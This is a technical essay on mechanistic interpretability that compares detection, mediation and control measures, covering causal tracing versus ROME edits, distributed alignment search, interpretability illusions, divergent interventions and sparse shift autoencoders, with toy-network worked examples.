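The figures are favorable because they use the best layer for each combination, and the middle row also uses the best number of heads and strength. Much of the failure under default settings therefore came from using settings that suited GPT-J, where Todd's group had found that about ten heads were enough, and not from the choice of heads alone.

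Still, in nearly half the combinations, no setting recovered 90% of the accuracy. The number of heads needed was also less predictable than the ranking suggests. For capitals in Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating out of English generally took more heads than translating into it.

The ranking may be part of the reason, because it scores heads one at a time and so undervalues heads that work only in combination, like the inputs to the AND gate. The two tests also use different prompts. The mediation test measures what a head contributes when the prompt contains ten scrambled examples, while the control test removes the examples. A head can pass on information about a task in the first setting even if its average activation isn't enough to make the model do the task in the second.

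### Where tracing finds a fact and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt. ROME works well, and people took its success as support for the tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the connection between tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts about which GPT-J answers correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, normally edit.

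For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues measured how much of the lost probability tracing restored there, and how well an edit at that layer worked. A typical edit makes the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If p is the probability of the new answer, then

edit success = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

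ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so within most layers there was hardly any variation for tracing to predict, and much of the layer's predictive power must come from the last one. But they also tried strengthening facts, erasing them, and restoring the answer that the noised prompt had produced, each with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning (ordinary further training, here confined to one layer or five). Across these conditions the choice of layer accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, so much of it remained for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

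The connection was strongest in a task Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing, in which the edited model has to give the right answer even though noise obscures the subject. This is close to what tracing does. When the model was edited by fine-tuning, tracing added about 3 points in this task and at most 1.5 in the others. The task of strengthening a fact has the same target answer but uses a clean prompt. The connection was weaker there, so they attribute the difference to the noise.

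They explain that a language model builds up information over many layers, each adding to a running total, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute, before or after it. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still find it puzzling, because rearranging a model's layers severely damages it, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

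The original toy network, with y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + 3·h3, shows that an edit can work through a unit that does not mediate the output. Suppose an engineer wants the output to be 5 when c = 1 and still 0 when c = 0, and may change only one output weight. Raising the weight on h1 from 2 to 5 works, and so does raising the weight on h2 from 0 to 3, since 2 + 3 = 5. Changing the weight on h3 has no effect, because h3 is always 0.

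| | c decodable | Natural indirect effect | Effect of adding 1 | Editing its weight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | 2 | 2 | yes |
| h2 | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| h3 | no | 0 | 3 | no |

Mediation misses h2, although the edit would work as well there as at h1. The edit requires a component that distinguishes the two cases, whether or not the network already uses the distinction. In this network, a probe would have been a better guide than mediation for editing, but a worse one for steering. Both are called "control", but editing changes what the model does with an activation, while steering changes the activation itself.

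Hase and colleagues accept that tracing reveals where a model carries information about a fact, but they object to using a successful edit as confirmation. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch tested this objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) by optimising changes to the activations of selected attention heads. Changes at randomly chosen heads worked about as well as changes at the heads a localisation method had picked, so success at the picked heads was little evidence that they were special.

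Phillip Guo and colleagues reported more favourable results for localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They distinguished methods that score components by their effect on the output from methods that identify the mechanism that looks up a fact. Edits confined to the lookup mechanism were more robust to changes in wording or answer format, and further training was less able to restore the old fact. Hase and colleagues had also tried other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases, and still found no useful connection with tracing. So the type of localisation seems to matter, as well as the goal of the edit.

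### How far the measures agree

These experiments don't show that detection, mediation and control are unrelated. Across 36 behaviours, separation along a steering vector predicted how reliably the vector steered, and function vectors made from mediating heads recovered at least half of the accuracy in about three quarters of cases. Tracing also helped Meng and colleagues with a coarser choice than which layer to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

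The experiments show that measuring one of these properties doesn't justify a claim about another. One head detects wealth-seeking almost perfectly but suppresses it, so a detection score can't establish even the sign of a steering effect. Likewise, a layer with a strong tracing effect may not be the best one to edit, and a successful edit to a layer doesn't establish that the fact was stored there.

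Counterexamples don't show how often the measurements disagree. To estimate that, researchers would need both measurements on a representative sample of components. Torop and colleagues' 90 vectors are the extremes of each group, and Hase and colleagues' facts are short English statements in models of at most 6 billion parameters. For now, a high detection or mediation score is a reasonable way to choose which components to test first. The test of control then has to include both signs and count the inputs that move the wrong way.

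## Causal abstraction, and effects created by the intervention itself

A component can mediate an effect, or give control over the output, without anyone knowing what quantity it holds. In causal abstraction, researchers make a more specific claim. They write a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and predict exactly what the network will output when one of those parts takes a different value.

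### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃. One algorithm computes S = x₁ + x₂ and then adds x₃. Another computes T = x₂ + x₃ and then adds x₁. Both always give the same answer, so ordinary runs can't show whether either describes the network.

An interchange intervention can. It runs a base input but gives one variable the value it takes on a source input. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (5, 4, 4) as the source, the predictions differ:

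| Taken from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| S | (5 + 4) + 3 = 12 |
| T | 1 + (4 + 4) = 9 |
| Everything | 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 |

Suppose the network has two hidden numbers, h1 = S + x₃ and h2 = S − x₃, and outputs y = h1. The activation is (6, 0) on the base input and (13, 5) on the source input. The first algorithm predicts an output of 12 when S is patched, but patching h1 gives 13 and patching h2 gives 6, so neither number corresponds to S. Patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes (6, 0) to (12, 6), which gives the predicted output.

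Although h1 carries the total rather than the intermediate sum, it would look like a perfect mediator in a mediation test, because patching it produces the whole change from 6 to 13.

The second algorithm fails in this layer no matter which patch we use. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activation, so the same patch must give them the same output. But if T takes its value from the source, the algorithm predicts outputs that differ by 1.

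### The accuracy score

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, measures how often the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (base–source pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's output) ÷ (all pairs tested)

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the causal model. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions, using only values that the network produces on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats agreement on such values as a weaker relation than full abstraction, which also covers arbitrary values.

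The score also needs a baseline, because a component with no effect can still score above zero. In the earlier toy network (h1 = c, h2 = c, h3 = 0 and y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + 3·h3), suppose the proposed algorithm has one variable, V = c, and outputs 2V. Patching h1 matches the algorithm on all four combinations of base and source. Patching h2 never changes the output, but it still scores 50 per cent because the network and the algorithm agree on the two combinations where base and source have the same c.

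Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also use the term "causal abstraction" more broadly in *Causal Abstraction* (2023, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025), for a general theory that includes patching, mediation analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering. Researchers can therefore work within causal abstraction without claiming to have found a variable of an algorithm.

### Learning the subspace

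In the adding network, we could work out the right direction from the formulas. For trained networks, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable.
2. Rotate the activation space and assign the first k rotated coordinates to the variable.
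3. Rotate the base and source activations, copy those k coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to make the predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA on new ones.

When k = 1, step 3 is the patch along a single direction that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. Researchers had to find k by trial and error until *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns k.

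The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word's meaning entails another's. The entailment subspace turned out to split into parts that represented the identities of the words, but the equality subspace did not split this way. So a perfect alignment for a variable doesn't rule out a more detailed description of the same subspace.

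### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited way of redescribing an activation, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to every network that meets five premises:

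- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second premise lets a complicated enough map identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, the map has to turn the new coordinates back into an activation, and the third premise guarantees that it can produce one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore implement the algorithm, whatever the network does.

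The theorem does not apply to the adding network, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activation, which violates the second premise. Language models probably satisfy that premise. Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random and rounding is ignored. They acknowledge that the third premise can fail in theory, because a model's final layer may be too narrow to make every word the most likely one, but cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

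Their experiments tested whether such maps can be learned. In the first, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to judge whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, DAS found the algorithm's equality variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third, which seems to show where the network computes them. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

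One algorithm, whose variable was a copy of the first vector, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the maps were too small for it, because further tests suggested that the activations did contain the vector.

The second experiment used sentences like the one about John and Mary in Zhang and Nanda's study, where the model must name the person who receives the book. The algorithm's single variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million didn't. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. For the largest model, which only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, a sufficiently complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

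The theorem doesn't cover these results, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task and so violates the fifth premise. A score of 100 per cent on such a model can't show that the model runs the algorithm.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to any such analysis.

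They also suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes a variable linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, scores from rotations followed the model's own performance far more closely than scores from non-linear maps did, but rotations sometimes scored higher than the model. Restricting the maps this way also requires independent evidence that the encoding is linear, since an experiment that assumes linear encoding can't establish it. A straight direction can misrepresent a variable such as the day of the week, whose values lie around a loop in Wurgaft and colleagues' work.

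The same dispute arose over probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property that the network doesn't represent in any useful form. A partial remedy used for probes also applies here. Researchers can run the whole search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much of the score remains. Vig and colleagues did the same with their mediation measurements.

### How precise the score is

Even with a fixed map, IIA is an estimate from a sample of inputs and interventions. Researchers often check the score as results come in, stop when it seems good enough, or search for failures. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Amir Asiaee, treats IIA as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check them.

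For n tests planned in advance, a simple 95 per cent interval extends

√(ln 40 ÷ 2n)

to either side of the estimate. With 5,000 tests, that is 1.9 percentage points. If the researcher may check after every test and stop at any time, the corresponding interval extends 4.6 points. A second method, which adapts to how much the results vary, is often much narrower. Researchers can also concentrate on likely failures, provided they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

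Asiaee applied this to a network that classifies handwritten digits and to smaller networks derived from it. Each test took two images, swapped each retained unit's value with probability p in both networks, and compared their predictions. One smaller network kept the 256 of 512 units that varied most. It agreed with the original in 99.0 per cent of tests at p = 0.1, but in 68.9 per cent at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, the adaptive method needed 64 tests to establish at least 90 per cent agreement, while the simple method needed 1,141.

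So a reported IIA is incomplete without the distribution of interventions used to measure it. Asiaee states that the intervals deal only with estimation. They can show that a score is really 99 per cent, but not that the algorithm describes the network, since the untrained Pythia models would also pass this test.

### An effect that no natural pathway carries

Linear maps avoid the theorem, but they have a problem that appears even with a single direction. In the toy network, take the direction halfway between h2, which has no effect on the output, and h3, which is always 0:

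v = (0, 1, 1)/√2

Patch along v from the run with c = 1, where the activation is (1, 1, 0), into the run with c = 0, where it is (0, 0, 0). The source extends 1/√2 along v and the base extends 0, so the patched activation is

(0, 0, 0) + (1/√2)·v = (0, 0.5, 0.5)

and the output is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The total effect of c is 2, so this patch seems to carry three quarters of it.

| Patched from c = 1 into c = 0 | Activation | Output |
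|---|---|---|
| h1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| h2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| h3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h2 and h3 together | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction v | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |

The two runs differ along h2. A patch along v turns that difference into a movement along v, and half of that movement is in h3, which no input activates. DAS searches for directions with a large effect, so it can find a direction like v if h1 is outside the part of the network it searches.

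Patching h2 and h3 together reveals the problem because the effect vanishes. If the pair carried c to the output, replacing both values should work at least as well as replacing part of them.

### The direction in the feed-forward block

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this phenomenon and found it in GPT2-small, using the task with John and Mary. Earlier research had worked out much of the circuit for this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but that research found no significant contribution from it.

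Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the signal in the hidden layer of that feed-forward block. They also looked for one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The block's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can, like h2, vary with the input without affecting anything later.

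The logit of the right name normally exceeds that of the wrong one by about 3.5. The table shows the percentage of this lead that each patch removed. A value above 100 means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

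Each part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so "disconnected" there means only that the main name-copying heads don't read that part. Removing the disconnected part barely changes the effect. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. In the toy network, v shows this same pattern.

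Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting to the training sentences doesn't explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A direction can therefore be linear and generalise to new sentences, the two safeguards that Sutter and colleagues discuss, and still depend on a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

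The illusory direction does look weak when measured by IIA. It reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, against 74.8 per cent for the direction in the residual stream, so a researcher who used IIA alone would probably have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in logits because several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and three changes of this size would reverse the answer.

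In GPT2-XL, they found directions in feed-forward blocks along which patching made the model place one landmark in another's city. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole block. They also showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001, out of a maximum of 1. The edit can create a new pathway through the block whether or not the fact was there before, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little effect.

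### Whether it is an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that intuitive and desirable explanations can also qualify as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. It attributes the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The adding network illustrates the first objection. The correct direction for S is (1, 1)/√2, but consider what happens if a researcher tests it only on pairs with the same total. For example, a base with S = 3 and x₃ = 3 has activations (6, 0), and a source with S = 5 and x₃ = 1 has activations (6, 4). Patching along the direction gives an output of 8, which is correct because S from the source plus x₃ from the base is 5 + 3. But patching either h1 or h2 alone does nothing, because h1 is the same in both runs and h2 is disconnected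 from the output, so the correct direction has the signature of an illusion. Pairs with different totals would remove this signature, because h1 would then vary.

Which mediators one finds also depends on the axes used to divide up the activation. In the original toy network, the directions (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2 both respond to c. By Pearl's definition, the natural indirect effect is 1.5 through the first and −1.5 through the second, and the two cancel on ordinary inputs. Someone who starts from these axes can say that the network contains two real mediators with opposite effects, while someone who starts from h2 and h3 will say that it contains none, even though the arithmetic is the same.

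Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their toy example depends on the choice of axes. They think the ambiguity matters less in a real model, because the alternative description would have to mix numbers from different components, such as the feed-forward block and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components contains a pair of mediators that cancel perfectly. Their argument is strongest where, as in GPT2-small, researchers already know which components write and read the signal. Without that knowledge, researchers can't tell which description is right from the effect of a patch along one direction.

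### Activations outside the normal range

The activation (0, 0.5, 0.5) never occurs in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such activations divergent and show that interventions routinely produce them. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the origin and so outside the disc. Unless the natural activations form a box aligned with the axes, patching single coordinates enough times will produce a divergent activation.

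Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with activations altered by three methods: shifting by a difference in averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. All three methods produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural samples differ from each other.

Divergence does not undermine a claim about the network's output if it lies entirely in directions that later computation ignores. It can also be harmless when a value affects the output only through its sign. Changing that value from 3 to 1 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

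The first of two forms of harm is a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which inputs of class A score above 0 and inputs of class B score 0. They then added the average difference between the classes to the activations for class B. This raised one input's score to 0.5, so the network classified it as A, but the whole score came from a unit that is off for every natural input of either class.

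The second is a dormant change, which does nothing in the contexts tested but alters behaviour in others. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives class A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75. When that number is between 0.75 and 1, the patch gives a third class, C, which no natural input would give in that range. Researchers would have to test every context to rule out dormant changes.

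Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. In the toy network:

| Patched activation | Output | Claim | Does the divergence undermine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | c affects the output through h1 | No, the output ignores h2 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | The network uses v to carry c to the output | Yes, the effect comes through h3, which is normally off |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | Patching along v changes the output | No, it does |

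To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, directions that produced less divergence also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

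### Planting hidden pathways

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) has since shown that this warning was justified. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. The added units stayed off on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathways to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

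Measuring how far a patched activation lay from its natural neighbours did not help identify successes that used a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, the AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because those successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger change.

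A test further downstream worked better. It restricts every later feed-forward neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

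DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the altered models, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through the more visible kind of pathway. On verb agreement, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT2-small but higher in the larger models. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut GPT2-small's share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 per cent. Liu and Chen didn't test this penalty on the other models.

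Planted pathways show what a search can find, but they don't show how often real models contain anything similar, so Liu and Chen also applied the downstream test to unmodified models. For ordinary patching, shifts by a difference in averages, and DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was DAS when barred from both the direction it would normally use and the direction in which activations vary most. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 remaining successes on verb agreement failed the test. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may compensate when the test restricts their neurons.

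The same threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which only the combination of their values was unnatural. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways of the first kind on these two tasks, but almost no evidence against those that depend on unnatural combinations.

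## Causal representation: variables that generate the data

The fourth sense of "causal" concerns the process that produced a network's input, whereas patching, steering and interchange interventions test what happens inside the network after it receives that input. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film is one of the causes of the review's text. In causal representation learning, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues described in 2021, researchers try to infer such hidden causes from data.

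Suppose that hidden variables c = (c₁, c₂, …) produce each observation x through an unknown function:

x = g(c)

Researchers see only x and want to recover c. Joshi and colleagues explain in *Position* that the variables in c count as causal because people can imagine intervening on them, for instance by having the reviewer write the same review with the opposite opinion. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether the opinion should be variable 1 or variable 2, or whether its scale should run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, so they aim to recover c up to reordering and rescaling. c is identifiable if enough data would guarantee this.

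### Why observations alone are not enough

Let c₁ be a review's sentiment and c₂ its formality, and suppose both are independent standard Gaussian variables, which have a bell-shaped distribution with average 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

u₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have average 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, as Gaussian variables mixed in this way are whenever their covariance is 0. So u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as c₁ and c₂. On a plot, the original pairs form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation.

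One could also claim that u₁ and u₂ generated the reviews, through a function that rotates u back to c and then applies g. This function would produce the same reviews with the same probabilities, so no number of reviews could show which pair of variables generated them. But interventions differ between the two accounts, because raising u₂ by 1 while holding u₁ fixed raises sentiment and formality by 0.71 each.

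Gaussian variables are a special case if g is linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums. If c₁ and c₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square and the rotation turns it into a diamond. At the corner of the diamond where u₂ is largest, u₁ must be 0, so the two aren't independent. A researcher who knows that the true variables are independent can therefore rule out u₁ and u₂.

This no longer works if g can be any smooth function. We can stretch each uniform variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squeeze the results back until they are uniform. The new variables are independent and uniform, like the originals, but each depends on both sentiment and formality. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen in 1999, and Francesco Locatello and colleagues in 2019, proved general results of this kind. Joshi and colleagues cite both to show that nobody can recover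 hidden variables from unlabelled data without assuming additional structure.

### What makes recovery possible

Data from several environments can supply that structure. In the Gaussian case with a linear g, we could add reviews from a second website where opinions are more extreme, so that sentiment has variance 4 and formality still has variance 1. On this site, the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the original variables are uncorrelated on both sites. An experiment that sets one of the hidden variables directly can also supply the needed structure. According to Joshi and colleagues, recovering both the variables and the causal relations between them typically requires data from several interventions.

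Another approach uses pairs of observations that differ in only a few variables. If two reviews differ by t in sentiment and not at all in formality, the change is (t, 0) in the true coordinates and (t/√2, t/√2) in the rotated ones. A researcher can therefore look for the coordinates in which such changes have the fewest nonzero entries.

But if sentiment and formality always change by the same amount, every change is (t, t) in the original coordinates and (0, √2·t) in the rotated ones, so the search for sparse changes picks the wrong variables.

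### Sparse shift autoencoders

Shruti Joshi, the lead author of *Position*, also led a project that applies this idea to language models. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, work with differences between activations:

1. Take pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, without labelling which. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" involve five concepts and differ in three.
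2. Compute the model's activation on each text and subtract one from the other.
3. Train an encoder to turn the difference into a list of numbers, mostly zeros, and a decoder to rebuild the difference from the list.

The decoder has a vector in activation space for each position in the list. If the method works, each position represents one concept, and its vector is the change in activation that the concept produces.

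The method assumes that the activation z depends linearly on the concepts. If z = Ac for some matrix A, a difference in activations is A times the difference in concepts, and any concept that stays the same within a pair cancels out. The activation can therefore carry far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the number that vary within pairs is no larger than the number of dimensions. The guarantee also needs the following conditions:

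- No varying concept's direction in activation space is a combination of the others' directions.
- The observed changes cover every varying concept.
- For any varying concept, the pairs that leave it alone must, taken together, change all the others.
- When several concepts change at once, the sizes of the changes vary continuously and have no fixed relation to one another.

The third condition is milder than it looks. With three varying concepts, every pair may change two of them, provided that all three combinations occur. The fourth is more demanding, because it excludes concepts with only two values whenever two of them change at once. (A weaker, more technical condition would also do.)

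Under the linear assumption and the first two conditions, an autoencoder that rebuilds the differences perfectly recovers the varying concepts up to an invertible linear map. Each decoder vector may still change every varying concept, so this isn't enough for steering. With all the conditions and the right limit on the average number of nonzero entries, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that each vector corresponds to exactly one concept, up to order and scale. Their proof reuses a 2023 argument by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues that any remaining mixture of the concepts would make the list less sparse.

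They tested the method on activations from the final layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The score is the mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the learned coordinates match the concept labels perfectly, ignoring order and scale. For Gemma, the table compares sparse shift autoencoders with GemmaScope (a published set of ordinary sparse autoencoders), the best of three ordinary types of sparse autoencoder trained on the same data, and a linear probe trained with labels.

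| Dataset | Sparse shift | GemmaScope | Best ordinary type | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (one concept varies) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gender (one concept varies) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, up to two changes per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
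| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The first two rows provide little evidence about the theorem, since a single varying concept has nothing to mix with. The fourth row is the most favourable evidence. Its concepts are correlated and change one at a time, as the theory requires, and the ordinary autoencoders do far worse. The probe did best on each of the last four datasets, which contain real sentences. The advantage over ordinary autoencoders on refusal is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.04.

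Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues also measured steering accuracy, which they define as the cosine similarity between a decoder vector and the actual difference in activations when one concept changes. Better recovery usually came with higher steering accuracy. A vector for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, transferred well to words for household objects, where ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

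However, a representation can supply better steering vectors while recovering the concepts less well. The theorem assumes that the list has exactly as many entries as there are varying concepts, but nobody knows that number for real text, so the researchers used lists as long as the activation. When they lengthened the list beyond the number of concepts, steering accuracy rose but the recovery score dropped substantially.

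### What ordinary sparse autoencoders guarantee

An ordinary sparse autoencoder represents the activations themselves sparsely, so it depends on which concepts occur together, whereas a sparse shift autoencoder depends on which concepts change together. According to Joshi and colleagues, finding a sparse set of directions that rebuilds the activations well doesn't show that it is the only such set. Automatically written descriptions of the features don't show that the set is unique either, because they can score highly even on random structure.

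Older guarantees for sparse methods of this kind require the true directions to be nearly uncorrelated. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues doubt that this holds for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. They also cite a 2025 result by O'Neill and colleagues that the simple encoders in common use cannot always compute the sparsest description, even when the directions are recoverable.

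Without a guarantee, low reconstruction error can't show that a feature is one of the variables that generated the text, so researchers need other evidence. Ordinary autoencoders can still do well. GemmaScope, for example, scored 0.86 on the language dataset.

### The causal inner product

"Causal" has a different meaning again in research on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from a language model's last step, which compares the final activation λ(x) with a vector γ(y) for each word y in the vocabulary:

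P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" treats a concept as a hidden variable whose value is caused by the context and in turn causes the next word. It specifies a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that value, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and a switch from English to French are separable, because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian are not separable, because no word can be in both French and Russian.

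If the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on share a direction γ_W, that direction works as a probe. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are proportional to λ(x) · γ_W. Steering needs a second vector, λ_W. Adding it to the activation raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but doesn't change the odds of "roi" over "king".

To get from one vector to the other, Park and colleagues need an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Training does not determine one. Suppose that two concepts have the word-space directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Double the first coordinate of every γ and halve the first coordinate of every λ. Every product λ · γ stays the same, and so does every probability, but the two directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose product is 3 instead of 0. (*On the Origins of Linear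 Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the optimisation process may still favour some of these equivalent solutions.)

A causal inner product is any inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a separable one. From the class of inner products that this allows, they choose

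⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The steering vector is then λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W.

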